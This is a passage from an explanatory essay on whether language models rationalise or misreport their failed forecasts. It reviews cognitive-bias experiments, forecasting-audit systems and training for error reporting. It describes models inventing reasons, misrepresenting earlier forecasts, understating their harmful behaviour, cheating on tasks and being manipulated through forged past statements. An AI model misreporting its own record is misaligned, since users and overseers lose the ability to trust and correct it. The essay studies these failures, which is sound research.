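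According to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first wrote that it had no information about an invasion and that none had happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

ChatGPT was contradicting a premise in the user's question and had made no earlier claim about Maduro to defend. Still, its reply shows that a model can readily explain away true reports of an event, and it could use the same explanations to defend a failed forecast.

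### A cutoff does not explain a denial

Marcus argues that language models are stuck at the date when their training data end and lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, instead attributes ChatGPT's wrong answer on 3 January to the software that controls when it searches, which failed to start a search. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, but when the magazine's researchers asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly.

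The later test is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers may have tested a repaired system. Marcus found that OpenAI had apparently fixed this particular problem within hours. But the fix also shows that the old training data didn't prevent a correct answer, so CJR is right that the cutoff alone can't explain the error. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation to answer it.

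A training cutoff also doesn't justify a model in saying "that didn't happen". The model would have no record of an event after the cutoff whether or not it happened, so the missing record shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely the event was.

The model can roughly estimate how unlikely such an event is, and it can use the user's question as evidence. Suppose it puts the odds of a capture at 1 to 2,000. Many people would ask why a capture had happened if it were real, and few would invent one. If a user is 10,000 times as likely to ask the question when the capture is real, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 83%. If the user is only 100 times as likely to ask, the odds become 1 to 20, or about 5%.

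Training could push a model towards the lower ratio. Developers want models to reject false premises, such as the nonexistent film scenes in the test by Dutta and colleagues. If the training data contains many invented premises and few that are surprising but true, a model may learn to treat surprising premises as probably invented.

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many test-like tasks that it came to treat almost anything as a test. A reader comment in *Gemini's hypothetical present* suggests that the behavior is a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either by comparing models trained with and without the suspected cause.

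### When doubt is reasonable

A model that believed everything in its input would be easy to deceive. Besides faking documents, users can forge the model's own past.

*Who Flips?* (2026) gave models arguments against their answers and varied only one clause, which either left the argument anonymous or said that the model had written it in an earlier session. Models changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when told that the argument was their own. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B but half a point for Llama-3.1-8B.

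In both this experiment and the one by Kumaran and colleagues, the model gave more weight to text attributed to it, although the results look opposite. In theirs, a model resisted changing an answer when it could see that the answer was its own. Text attributed to the model makes it less likely to change its current answer if the text supports that answer, and more likely to change it if the text opposes it. A user could exploit this by inventing a forecast or a retraction and attributing it to the model.

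Claude's second step in the Maduro case is the best remedy when a search tool is available. Without one, a model can still write that, if the agency's notice is genuine, the Harbour Line forecast was wrong. This allows for the risk of forgery without treating it as a reason to believe that the line opened.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

The incidents can't show whether a model defends a position because the position is its own. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Kernels of Selfhood*, using a method from research on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In studies with humans, participants write an essay against their own view. Their attitudes often shift towards what they wrote, especially if they think they chose to write it.

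In the first study, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution. They then told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point scales. After the essays about Putin, its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had argued.

The second study had 900 runs. In half of them, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. The table shows the average ratings of Putin in standard deviations, where higher is more favourable.

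| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and critical essays was 1.76 when the model had no choice and 2.32 when it seemed to have one. Apparent choice increased the shift, but about three-quarters of the gap was there without it. The increase was clear for the favourable essays but small for the critical ones, where it was not statistically significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical ratings.

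Better essays could have been more persuasive, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate their quality. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

Lehr and colleagues make a misleading comparison when they point out that the effects in the model are far larger than those in people. They divided each difference by the spread within a group. In a human study, that spread comes from different people with different opinions, but here it came from rerunning one model, whose ratings probably vary much less. Dividing by a smaller spread makes the same shift look larger.

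Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that a model responds to all the text in its context, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study three times, in some versions supplying the essay in the user's message instead of having GPT-4o write it. GPT-4o's ratings shifted towards the essay in every version.

This is a strong objection to the first study, but it doesn't settle the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether the model was given a choice, and Lehr's team had already accepted that the essay's tone might carry over into later answers. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues report new data that they think refute the critique. They add that they had described the model as mimicking human dissonance, not as having feelings.

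The original paper went further and concluded that GPT-4o had developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". But the effect of choice has a simpler explanation. In ordinary writing, someone who chooses to praise a politician is more likely to like him than someone who praises him under orders. A model that predicts which ratings would follow each essay should therefore shift its ratings further when the text mentions a choice. It could do this without any wish to be consistent, as long as it had learned what choices reveal about people.

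### Money after a failed investment

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing project because one has already invested in it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in people in 1976 by having them divide research money between two parts of a company. Participants who had themselves chosen the failing part earlier gave it the most.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted this exercise for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of the runs, the model first invested $10 million in one of two divisions. In the other half, it was told that a predecessor had made that investment. It was then told that the chosen division had done well or badly, and it divided another $20 million between the two. The table shows the average amount of this second investment, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen first.

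| Who made the first investment | It did badly | It did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The model cut funding after a bad result, and it cut slightly more when it had made the earlier decision itself. This is the opposite of what Staw found. The result calls for caution because the prompts kept the story of the original exercise, including its dates of 1967 and 1972. The exercise is famous, so the model may have learned the right answer from textbooks.

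A second study had the model advise a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 attempts, the model never endorsed putting more money into a failing division. But the other figures are hard to believe. The model reportedly backed a move away from the original division in 86% of cases after success and only 13% after failure, yet the paper counts these endorsements as support for escalation. The coding or the labels seem to be wrong, so the study adds little.

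Escalation did appear when two copies of the model discussed the decision. It occurred in 99.2% of discussions between equals and 46.2% of those between a boss and an adviser. Each copy may have treated the other's agreement as further evidence, even though both had the same weights.

In the last study, the model played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The character's stock options depended on the division, and the prompt added a divorce, a child's college fees and a threat to the character's job. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

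Barkett and colleagues see this as a sign that threats to identity make models escalate. But the prompt supplied the identity, and a writer asked what such a man would do might well give the same answer. Given his stock options, propping up the division might even serve the character's interests. The result shows that a role can produce escalation, but not that a model protects its own past decisions, since the model had made none.

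Other work found escalation without such pressure. *CogBias* (2026) reports that models in a 2024 study recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent, even when stopping had the higher expected value. Such prompts emphasise the lost money, whereas Barkett's first study emphasised the results. Models may respond to whichever the prompt emphasises more.

### Explaining a failure

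People often take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which CogBias cites, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases, including this one, on 20 models. They found every bias in at least some of the models.

Each test used two versions of a management decision that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. The score is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance. Dividing this way makes small effects look large. If one answer matches the reference exactly, the score is at its maximum whether the other is one step away or six.

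The finding that "at least some" models are biased is also modest, because one biased model out of 20 would be enough to support it. The tests put the model in the role of a manager at an invented company, so they can show that it reproduces a manager's excuses, but that situation differs from one in which a model explains why its own answer failed.

One study, *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), examines explanations of real failed forecasts. It used a version of GPT-4o to estimate the chances that takeovers would go through, then used GPT-5 to classify the main cause of each of the first model's 100 worst errors.

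| Main cause, according to GPT-5 | Errors |
|---|---|
| Missing, outdated or wrong information in the prompt | 60 |
| Missed a signal that was in the prompt | 20 |
| Stated probability too high or too low | 17 |
| Limits of the method | 3 |

In one case, the forecaster gave a deal a 98% chance of success without having seen the terms of the offer, which required the owners of two-thirds of the shares to accept. The deal failed. The study attributes the forecasting error to the missing terms, and describes the reasoning in such cases as coherent given the prompt.

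Blaming the unseen terms is partly an excuse, because a forecast of 98% leaves almost no room for them to change the outcome. To tell whether the forecaster was unlucky or overconfident, we would need the results of all the forecasts made without seeing the terms, including those that came true.

GPT-5 was explaining another model's errors, so its preference for missing information as an explanation can't be self-serving in the usual sense. To test for self-serving bias, researchers could show a model the same failed forecast twice, once labeled as its own and once as another model's, and compare its explanations.

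### Learning more from wins than from losses

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model learns less from an outcome that reflects badly on its own choice. Claude v1.3, an early model, gambled in four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines. It visited each casino 24 times, and before every choice the prompt listed the results so far.

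To interpret its choices, the researchers fitted a standard formula from psychology. After each result, the expected value V of a machine changes to

V + α(r − V),

where r is the payout and α is the learning rate. A rate of 0 means that the result has no effect, and a rate of 1 means that the last result replaces everything before it. The researchers allowed one rate for results that were better than expected and another for those that were worse. The best fit was 0.87 for good results and 0.10 for bad ones.

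Suppose the model expects 25 cents from a machine that pays either 50 cents or nothing. After a win, its estimate rises to about 47 cents. After a loss, it falls only to 22.5 cents. At these rates it would take six losses in a row to undo one win.

The model learned more from good results than from bad ones when they came from the machine it had chosen. When the prompt also gave the result that the other machine would have produced, the model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. In both cases, it learned more from results that supported its choice. When someone else did the choosing, the model learned equally from good and bad results.

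Schubert and colleagues also trained artificial agents solely to win as much as possible in such games, and these agents showed the same three patterns. If the patterns help an agent win, they need not come from a wish to have been right, even though they resemble a gambler's refusal to admit a mistake. They plausibly help by keeping an agent from abandoning a good machine after a little bad luck.

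Another possible explanation is that the models tended to repeat their last choice, for whatever reason. The researchers couldn't observe learning directly, so they inferred it from choices. A model with this tendency will stay with a machine after a loss, and the formula may register that as a low learning rate for bad results. Gumaan's small models repeated failed commands largely because those commands were in the text, and something similar could have happened here.

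The result may not apply to newer models. o4-mini cut funding sharply after its own bad investment. Qwen3-8B reacted more to bad news than to good in Zeng and Zhang's hospital experiment, where the patients' readings did not depend on any choice by the model.

### What "rationalization" assumes

"Rationalisation" has a weak and a strong meaning. In the weak sense, a person or a model gives reasons that played no part in producing the answer. Zhang and colleagues' models did this when they wrote "No" and then invented a factorisation to support it, and Gemini did something similar with its "dead giveaways". In the strong sense, the speaker gives reasons to avoid the discomfort of having been wrong, which requires a motive.

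None of the experiments on essays, investments and gambling requires one, since imitation of human writing or training to win could produce each result.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offer more direct evidence for imitation in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth the same. In one study, the prompt added that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency, since anyone would rather have 12 than 11. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices.

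The models also copied behaviour that the prompt described as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Depending on the summary, people weighed losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the reported figure was higher. This result is less striking than it sounds because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, an instruction that the currency studies did not include.

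In all these tests, the prompt contained the human behaviour. The tests therefore don't show that models pick up dissonance or escalation from their training data, though they probably do, since the data include decades of research on both. The presence of that research also makes it hard to demonstrate that a model has a motive. In a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, people changed their attitudes less after writing an essay if they believed a pill was making them tense, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. A model that behaved the same way might only have learned how such experiments turn out.

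Kumaran's model and the models in *Who Flips?* responded differently depending on whose text it was, so imitation can't mean blind copying. But a model can track who wrote a text without having a stake in the writer's reputation, just as a novelist tracks which character said what.

A drive to protect one's beliefs should also sometimes strengthen them when they are challenged, as Festinger expected of Martin's followers. Qi and Lerman, who describe their experiment in terms of cognitive dissonance, found no consistent effect of this kind in the four models they tested. Two of the models moved further when certain measures of uncertainty were higher, but the correlations were below 0.2, so uncertainty explained less than 4% of the variation.

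Users usually don't need to know why a model defends its earlier claim. If it invents reasons why an agency's notice must be fake, those reasons are useless whether or not anything in the model resembles embarrassment. The cause matters more to developers. A model that imitates human excuses might improve if trained on more examples of people admitting they were wrong, whereas a model that lacks recent news would benefit more from a search tool.

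### Reinterpretation and deadline shifts

No published experiment seems to directly test the two most familiar defences of a failed forecast, which are changing its meaning and giving a new date without mentioning the miss. In such a test, researchers would ask a model for a clearly worded, dated forecast, later tell it that the forecast had failed, and count how often it used each defence. The takeover study comes closest, but there a different model explained the errors, and it did so because the researchers asked it to.

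Evidence about related behaviour supports different predictions. Models that give way under mild pressure might admit a failed forecast as soon as a user complains, but those that imitate human writing might shift the deadline, because announcements of delayed projects often give a new date without mentioning the old one.

The wording of the user's question could matter just as much. If the user asks on 1 July when the Harbour Line will open, the natural answer is a new date, and a model could leave out its failed forecast without defending it. A reply that redefines "opening" when the user asks whether the January forecast was right would be much stronger evidence of a defence, because that question is hard to answer without discussing the forecast.

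## Reviewing a prediction after the outcome is known

On 1 July, the user in the Harbour Line example might ask the model to review its January forecast and explain what it will do differently. In a good review, the model recovers what it forecast (a 90% chance of paying passengers by 30 June), compares that with the outcome, judges whether 90% was reasonable given the information available in January, and decides whether to change its later forecasts.

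The first two steps are easy if the January text is still available. The third is harder, because the model must judge without using information it has gained since January. The fourth depends on the third. If a June flood caused the miss, the model should give the next such line about the same probability, but if the model overlooked a published schedule, it should learn to look for one.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Experiments on how well models assess their own performance mainly use quizzes and similar tasks. Studies of forecasting systems use real forecasts, but they measure whether later forecasts are more accurate, not whether the model described its earlier forecast honestly.

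### Estimating one's own score

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks. After each task, the people and the chatbots estimated how many of their answers were right.

Two of the tasks were real forecasts, about American football games in the 2023 season and the 2024 Oscars. The accuracy estimates were made before the games and the ceremony, so neither task involved reviewing a failed forecast. ChatGPT picked 66.4% of the football winners and estimated it would pick 67.1%, while Google's Bard picked 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. Gemini, Bard's successor, named an average of 6.13 of nine Oscar winners, and its average estimate was also 6.13.

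These averages come from few trials, and a model can estimate the total well without being able to tell which forecasts will fail. In pairs of football forecasts with one right and one wrong, ChatGPT had been more confident in the right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The other tasks were a drawing game like Pictionary, trivia on subjects such as sport and video games, and questions about an unnamed university. In these tasks, participants also predicted their scores beforehand. Each table cell gives the average predicted score, the real score and the estimate made afterwards.

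| | Drawings (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 / 9.7 | 18.0 / 15.5 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 / 16.1 | 17.1 / 13.8 / 17.2 | 22.7 / 16.3 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 9.8 / 16.5 | 17.8 / 16.7 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 / 16.2 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 / 13.2 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 14.1 / 17.5 |

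Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten drawings. It recognised fewer than one in 20, but afterwards it estimated that it had recognised more than 14, which was even less accurate than its prediction.

Before making the prediction, Gemini had guessed at five practice drawings and was then shown the right answers. If those drawings were as hard for it as the others, it would have got all five wrong in about 79% of the runs. It still predicted that it would recognise half of the next 20. This is the closest the study comes to showing a model disregard evidence of its own failures.

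Cash and colleagues conclude that language models can't learn from their own experience. The estimates made after answering are weak evidence for this, because participants received no feedback in the main rounds and could learn only from the experience of answering. The researchers suggest that models lack the cues people have, such as noticing that a question felt hard. But Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both of its tasks, and Sonnet's after one of its two. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Oppenheimer suggests that a chatbot might do better after thousands or millions of trials.

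Newer models are still overconfident, but their other self-ratings can be more informative. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task took and the model's ability to do it. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted wrong answers better than confidence did.

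On the harder tasks, replacing confidence with each model's most informative rating improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones by 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. On this scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The comparison favors the most informative rating, because confidence is one of the seven ratings and the best of them can never do worse than it. However, adding effort to confidence also improved predictions.

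A model's rating of its own effort can help predict failure even if the model feels no effort, perhaps because the rating reflects how hard the question looks. However, the tasks were not forecasts, and a forecast that was easy to make can still be wrong.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey work on whether models can monitor and regulate their own thinking. They place Cash's study among those that find models far from capable of this, and cite others that find behaviour resembling it. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition, and that some use the term for any revision of an answer.

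### The effect of knowing the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read how it ended, and they gave that ending a higher probability than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know it.

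A similar test works well on models, because a fresh session has no memory of any other. Researchers can give three copies of a model the information that was available about the Harbour Line in January. They tell one copy that the line opened on time, tell another that it didn't, and tell the third nothing about the outcome. They then ask each copy what probability a careful forecaster should have given in January for a June opening.

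Without hindsight bias, the three answers should agree, apart from random variation that researchers can average out over many runs. If the answers were 85% from the copy given no outcome, 93% from the copy told the event happened, and 60% from the copy told it did not, then knowing the outcome would have raised the estimate by 8 points in one case and lowered it by 25 in the other. The event must be invented or later than the model's training data, because otherwise the copy given no outcome might have learned the outcome in training.

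In another version of the test, the model must recall its own forecast after learning the outcome. This tests little if the forecast is still in the text, since the model can copy it. If the forecast is missing, the model has to reconstruct it, and knowing the outcome can affect what it reconstructs.

Hindsight can lead a model to give itself too much credit or too much blame when it reviews a wrong prediction. It might write in July that it had warned about the signals, when its January reply mentioned them in one sentence and then gave a 90% chance of opening on time. Or it might write that it should have foreseen the delay because the signal supplier had made a cautious remark, even though suppliers often make such remarks about lines that open on schedule.

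In both cases the delay looks more predictable in July than it was in January. Saying "I nearly said so" makes a bad forecast look better, and saying "I should have known" makes a sound forecast look like a mistake. The second is easy to confuse with honesty because it sounds self-critical.

Taking too much blame for a miss can also make a model's later forecasts worse. Suppose its 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, but after one miss it starts giving 70% in similar cases. Its average Brier score, for which lower is better, would rise in those cases from 0.09 to 0.09 + (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.13.

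Tetlock's experts defended their failed predictions as "almost right", whereas hindsight bias makes the actual outcome look nearly inevitable. A model that imitates human accounts of failed predictions could produce either kind of explanation.

One safeguard is to give a fresh copy of the model only the January information and ask it for a forecast. If it also gives about 90%, the original forecast is less likely to have overlooked something obvious. But the copy shares the original's blind spots, so forecasts that people made in January are a better comparison.

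### Marking the parts of a forecast

A reviewer can be more specific if the model recorded how it arrived at its probability. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system called AuditForecast that does this. It starts from a base probability p₀, usually from a simple quantitative model, and multiplies the odds by a number for each further piece of evidence:

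final odds = p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each LR is an estimated likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

For example, the system forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The latest price, $296.71, and the usual size of daily movements gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The system multiplied the odds by 0.85 because the wider market looked weak, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to hold above $300, and by 1.12 because Apple's recent results were good. The final odds were 0.229, a probability of about 19%. The shares did not close above $300.

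In the audit, published in September 2026, another model reviewed such forecasts after the outcome. It searched the web for what had happened between the forecast and the deadline, and then marked each factor:

- Its direction was correct, wrong or ambiguous.
- Its size was reasonable, overstated, understated or hard to judge.

The auditing model also listed important factors the forecaster had missed and marked whether evidence for each was obtainable when the forecaster gave its probability. In the Harbour Line case, a supplier's January announcement of a delay would count as obtainable, but a flood in June would not.

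Cao and colleagues applied this audit to stock-price forecasts by GPT-5.4. The auditor judged the direction correct for 73% of the factors and the size reasonable for 66%, and it marked sizes as overstated much more often than understated. The forecaster had included 74% of the factors it could have found. It used news of a ceasefire with Iran, which lifted the whole market, in only about half of the relevant forecasts, although the news often appeared in its own search results.

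These percentages are hard to interpret because the auditor knew the outcome. Suppose weak market prices in the morning usually lower the odds of a rise by 15%. If the market then rallies, the auditor may mark the factor's direction as wrong, even though 0.85 was the right multiplier given the evidence available at the time. A perfect forecaster would therefore score below 100%. Factors may also look overstated only because the events they pointed to didn't happen.

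Asking whether evidence was obtainable at the time is a good defence against hindsight bias. But an auditor that has just read that the ceasefire caused a rally may still overestimate how clearly the early news pointed to a ceasefire. Cao and colleagues could check this by having a second auditor mark the factors without seeing any later news.

AuditForecast made better forecasts than an agent that used the same model but searched and reasoned freely. With GPT-5.4, its average Brier score was 0.1225 against 0.1342 on Polymarket questions, and 0.0870 against 0.1028 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. This improvement came from how the system constructs its forecasts. The researchers did not feed the audit's findings back into the system, so they have not shown that the audit improves later accuracy.

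### Learning from resolved questions

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) feeds reviews of past predictions back to forecasting agents through a memory sorted by type of question. For each type, the memory stores factors worth checking, common ways of misreading them, and advice on how confident to be. For a question about an app's place in a sales ranking, the advice might be to look at recent movement in the ranking and not rely on the app's general popularity.

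The system updates its memory of lessons every week. Once the outcome of a question is known, the model writes a new analysis using evidence published after the outcome. It compares this analysis with its original reasoning and looks for missing factors, misleading signals and misplaced confidence. It then revises the memory in several rounds, which should remove lessons that fit only one event.

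Chang and colleagues tested the system over four weeks on two question sets, Prophet Arena and FutureX. The table gives average Brier scores. They add the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question their score is twice the one used for the Harbour Line.

| Model and questions | No memory | Reflexion | Memory never revised | Memory revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
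| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

In all four comparisons, the model's later predictions were more accurate with a memory than without one. In three, most of the gain came from the initial memory, before any weekly revision. The revisions improved the score by a further 0.008 to 0.027.

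Reflexion, an older method, has the model write a reflection on each resolved forecast and retrieves the relevant ones later. It didn't change GPT-5-mini's average on Prophet Arena and helped less than ForecastCompass elsewhere. Writing about past errors therefore isn't enough by itself, and the form of the lessons seems to matter. On FutureX, with either the factors alone or the advice on confidence alone, GPT-5-mini got about two-thirds of the full improvement.

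The analyses behind these lessons were unreliable. Lower scores are better, and a model that identified every outcome with certainty would score 0. When the models analysed the questions using evidence from after the outcome, GPT-5-mini scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena and 0.197 on FutureX, and Gemini scored 0.187 and 0.241. Both models scored better on both benchmarks with a revised memory and no such evidence.

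Chang and colleagues suggest hindsight bias and overconfidence as reasons for the poor scores. But hindsight bias alone can't explain them, because giving a higher probability to what happened improves a Brier score. The models must often have given substantial probability to outcomes that did not happen, even with the later evidence. Combining lessons from many questions may have limited the damage from these mistakes.

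*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system in which a language model revises a numerical forecast of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route to account for holidays and other events. If a revision is found to have increased the error once the real sales are known, the software prompts the model to write a one-sentence lesson to guide similar revisions.

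The researchers tested the system's memory over three consecutive weeks in January. The system had no memories to draw on in the first week, so the table shows the average percentage error for the other two.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Second week | 12.35% | 13.15% |
| Third week | 7.96% | 5.23% |

The system's forecast was slightly worse in the second week and clearly better in the third when it could read its memory than when it could not. These are only two comparisons on one route, so chance could account for much of the difference.

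The one-sentence lessons also don't account for the improvement. According to Liao and colleagues, the useful entries were the ratios of real sales to the numerical forecast, 1.025 in the first week and 1.181 in the second. The model could infer from these ratios, without an explanation of the errors, that the numerical forecast was increasingly too low.

Asking for a lesson after every harmful revision could also gradually discourage useful revisions. If 60% of a model's revisions help, the other 40% will still produce criticisms, even if each revision was reasonable when the model made it. The risk is greater if the model trusts its notes as readily as the agents in FutureSim did.

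### Useful lessons and honest ones

A lesson can improve later forecasts without admitting that an earlier one failed. After the Harbour Line miss, the model might save any of these notes:

- "Signal tests often overrun, so lower the chance of an on-time opening if they have not begun three months before."
- "In January I gave a 90% chance of passengers by 30 June. The line did not open."
- "As I warned in January, signal tests often overrun."

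The first note may be useful, but it leaves out the failed forecast. The second is honest but gives no guidance for the next tram line. The third misreports what the model forecast but gives roughly the same guidance as the first, so a test of later accuracy would score those two about equally.

The memory in ForecastCompass leaves out particular events and their results so that it contains only general lessons. A model with only this memory could not report its earlier forecasts to a user. Chang and colleagues also found that a memory built with GPT-5-mini improved forecasts by Gemini, which had made none of the forecasts used to build it. A model can evidently benefit from lessons from another model's errors without acknowledging any error of its own.

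In Liao's system, the software works out whether a revision increased the error and states the result in the prompt. The model explains the failure but doesn't have to discover or admit it. The software also logs every revision and prevents the model from changing the original numerical forecast or past sales data, so the record is reliable even if the model's explanations are not.

Forecasting systems should record the model's exact forecasts and their outcomes in a log that the model can't edit. If the model later claims that it predicted the outcome, the user can check the log. The system should also keep a separate set of lessons that can change as evidence accumulates.

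### Naming the decisive facts in advance

A model can still make excuses for a wrong forecast when its probabilities are logged. In July, for example, it could blame the missed opening on the signal supplier. To limit this, it could state in January which facts its forecast depended on and what it would forecast if those facts turned out differently.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the signals will arrive by April. It gives the line a 96% chance of opening by 30 June if they do, and a 36% chance if they don't. Its overall probability that the line will open by 30 June is then 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 90%.

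If the signals arrive late, the supplier's delay will be a true explanation in July, but the model's 90% forecast of delivery will also have failed. If they arrive on time and the line still doesn't open, late delivery can't be the explanation, and the model's 96% forecast will have failed. Either way, one of the model's forecasts still failed, and the explanation only helps to identify which one.

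Reviewing a prediction works best if the model can identify the facts that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tested a version of this ability. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

The main test used 59 college basketball games. A small GPT model read scouting reports on both teams and predicted which facts forecasts of the game would disagree on. It also made nine separate forecasts of each game from the same reports. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts to find the facts on which the two actually disagreed.

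For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model generated a question in advance about whether free throws would be decisive, but one question that actually divided its forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the two lists, the researchers grouped questions with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists. Only 13.4% did, compared with an average of 39.2% when they randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. On 15 Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% with the real labels and 70.9% with shuffled ones. The basketball result is more convincing because, in the Metaculus test, the forecasting model could search the web while the model naming the facts saw only the question.

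A result below the shuffled figure means that the model named different questions from those that divided its forecasts. It doesn't mean that the model would do better by guessing. The shuffled figure is how often the groups would mix if both lists came from the same pool, and two lists on completely different subjects would never mix. Asking the model for more specific facts left the overlap at about 17%.

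Reber and colleagues also tried extracting the important questions from a single finished forecast. For basketball, this gave an overlap of 18.8%, much closer to the shuffled figure of 25.1%. Reviewing one forecast's reasoning can therefore recover some of the facts that mattered, but it misses others that would have appeared if the model had forecast the same game again.

However, disagreement between forecasts is an imperfect test for a commitment. If all nine runs of the Harbour Line forecast assumed that the signals would arrive by April, the delivery would not count as a crux, even though a late delivery could still be the fact most likely to overturn the forecast. The study shows that models are poor at predicting where their own forecasts will differ, but not that they can't name what would change their minds.

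Reber and colleagues describe a related test, CruxBench, which measures how far a prediction market moves when a question named by a model is settled. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a method that picks the time of the answer at random. Learning the result of a fair coin flip gives 1 bit. These scores suggest that current models are only slightly better than chance at naming questions whose answers will move a forecast.

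Even an incomplete list of reasons limits later excuses. If the model named signals and staffing in January but blames ticket machines in July, the user can see that the explanation is new. It may still be true, but the model either gave it no weight when it made the forecast or did not write it down.

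## Training models to report their own errors

A log that the model can't edit lets a user catch a false account of an earlier forecast, but whether the model gives a true account depends largely on its training, especially reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a grader (often another model) scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A model trained this way will tend to admit errors if admissions score better than denials, and to leave them out if replies that look successful score better.

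Asking a model to be frank achieves little without training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models short descriptions of situations and asked how they would behave. Their answers barely correlated with their actual behaviour (0.04, where 1 is perfect), and they understated their own harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about a generic subject instead of the model itself.

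None of the training experiments described here used forecasts. They concern broken instructions, factual answers, secret instructions, shortcuts in training tasks, and maths problems.

### A report that costs nothing

Researchers at OpenAI have trained models to write confessions, which are separate reports on where an answer fell short. The model is asked for the confession after its main answer, and the confession is rewarded only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. A model that cheated on the main task keeps the reward for cheating and can earn another for reporting it.

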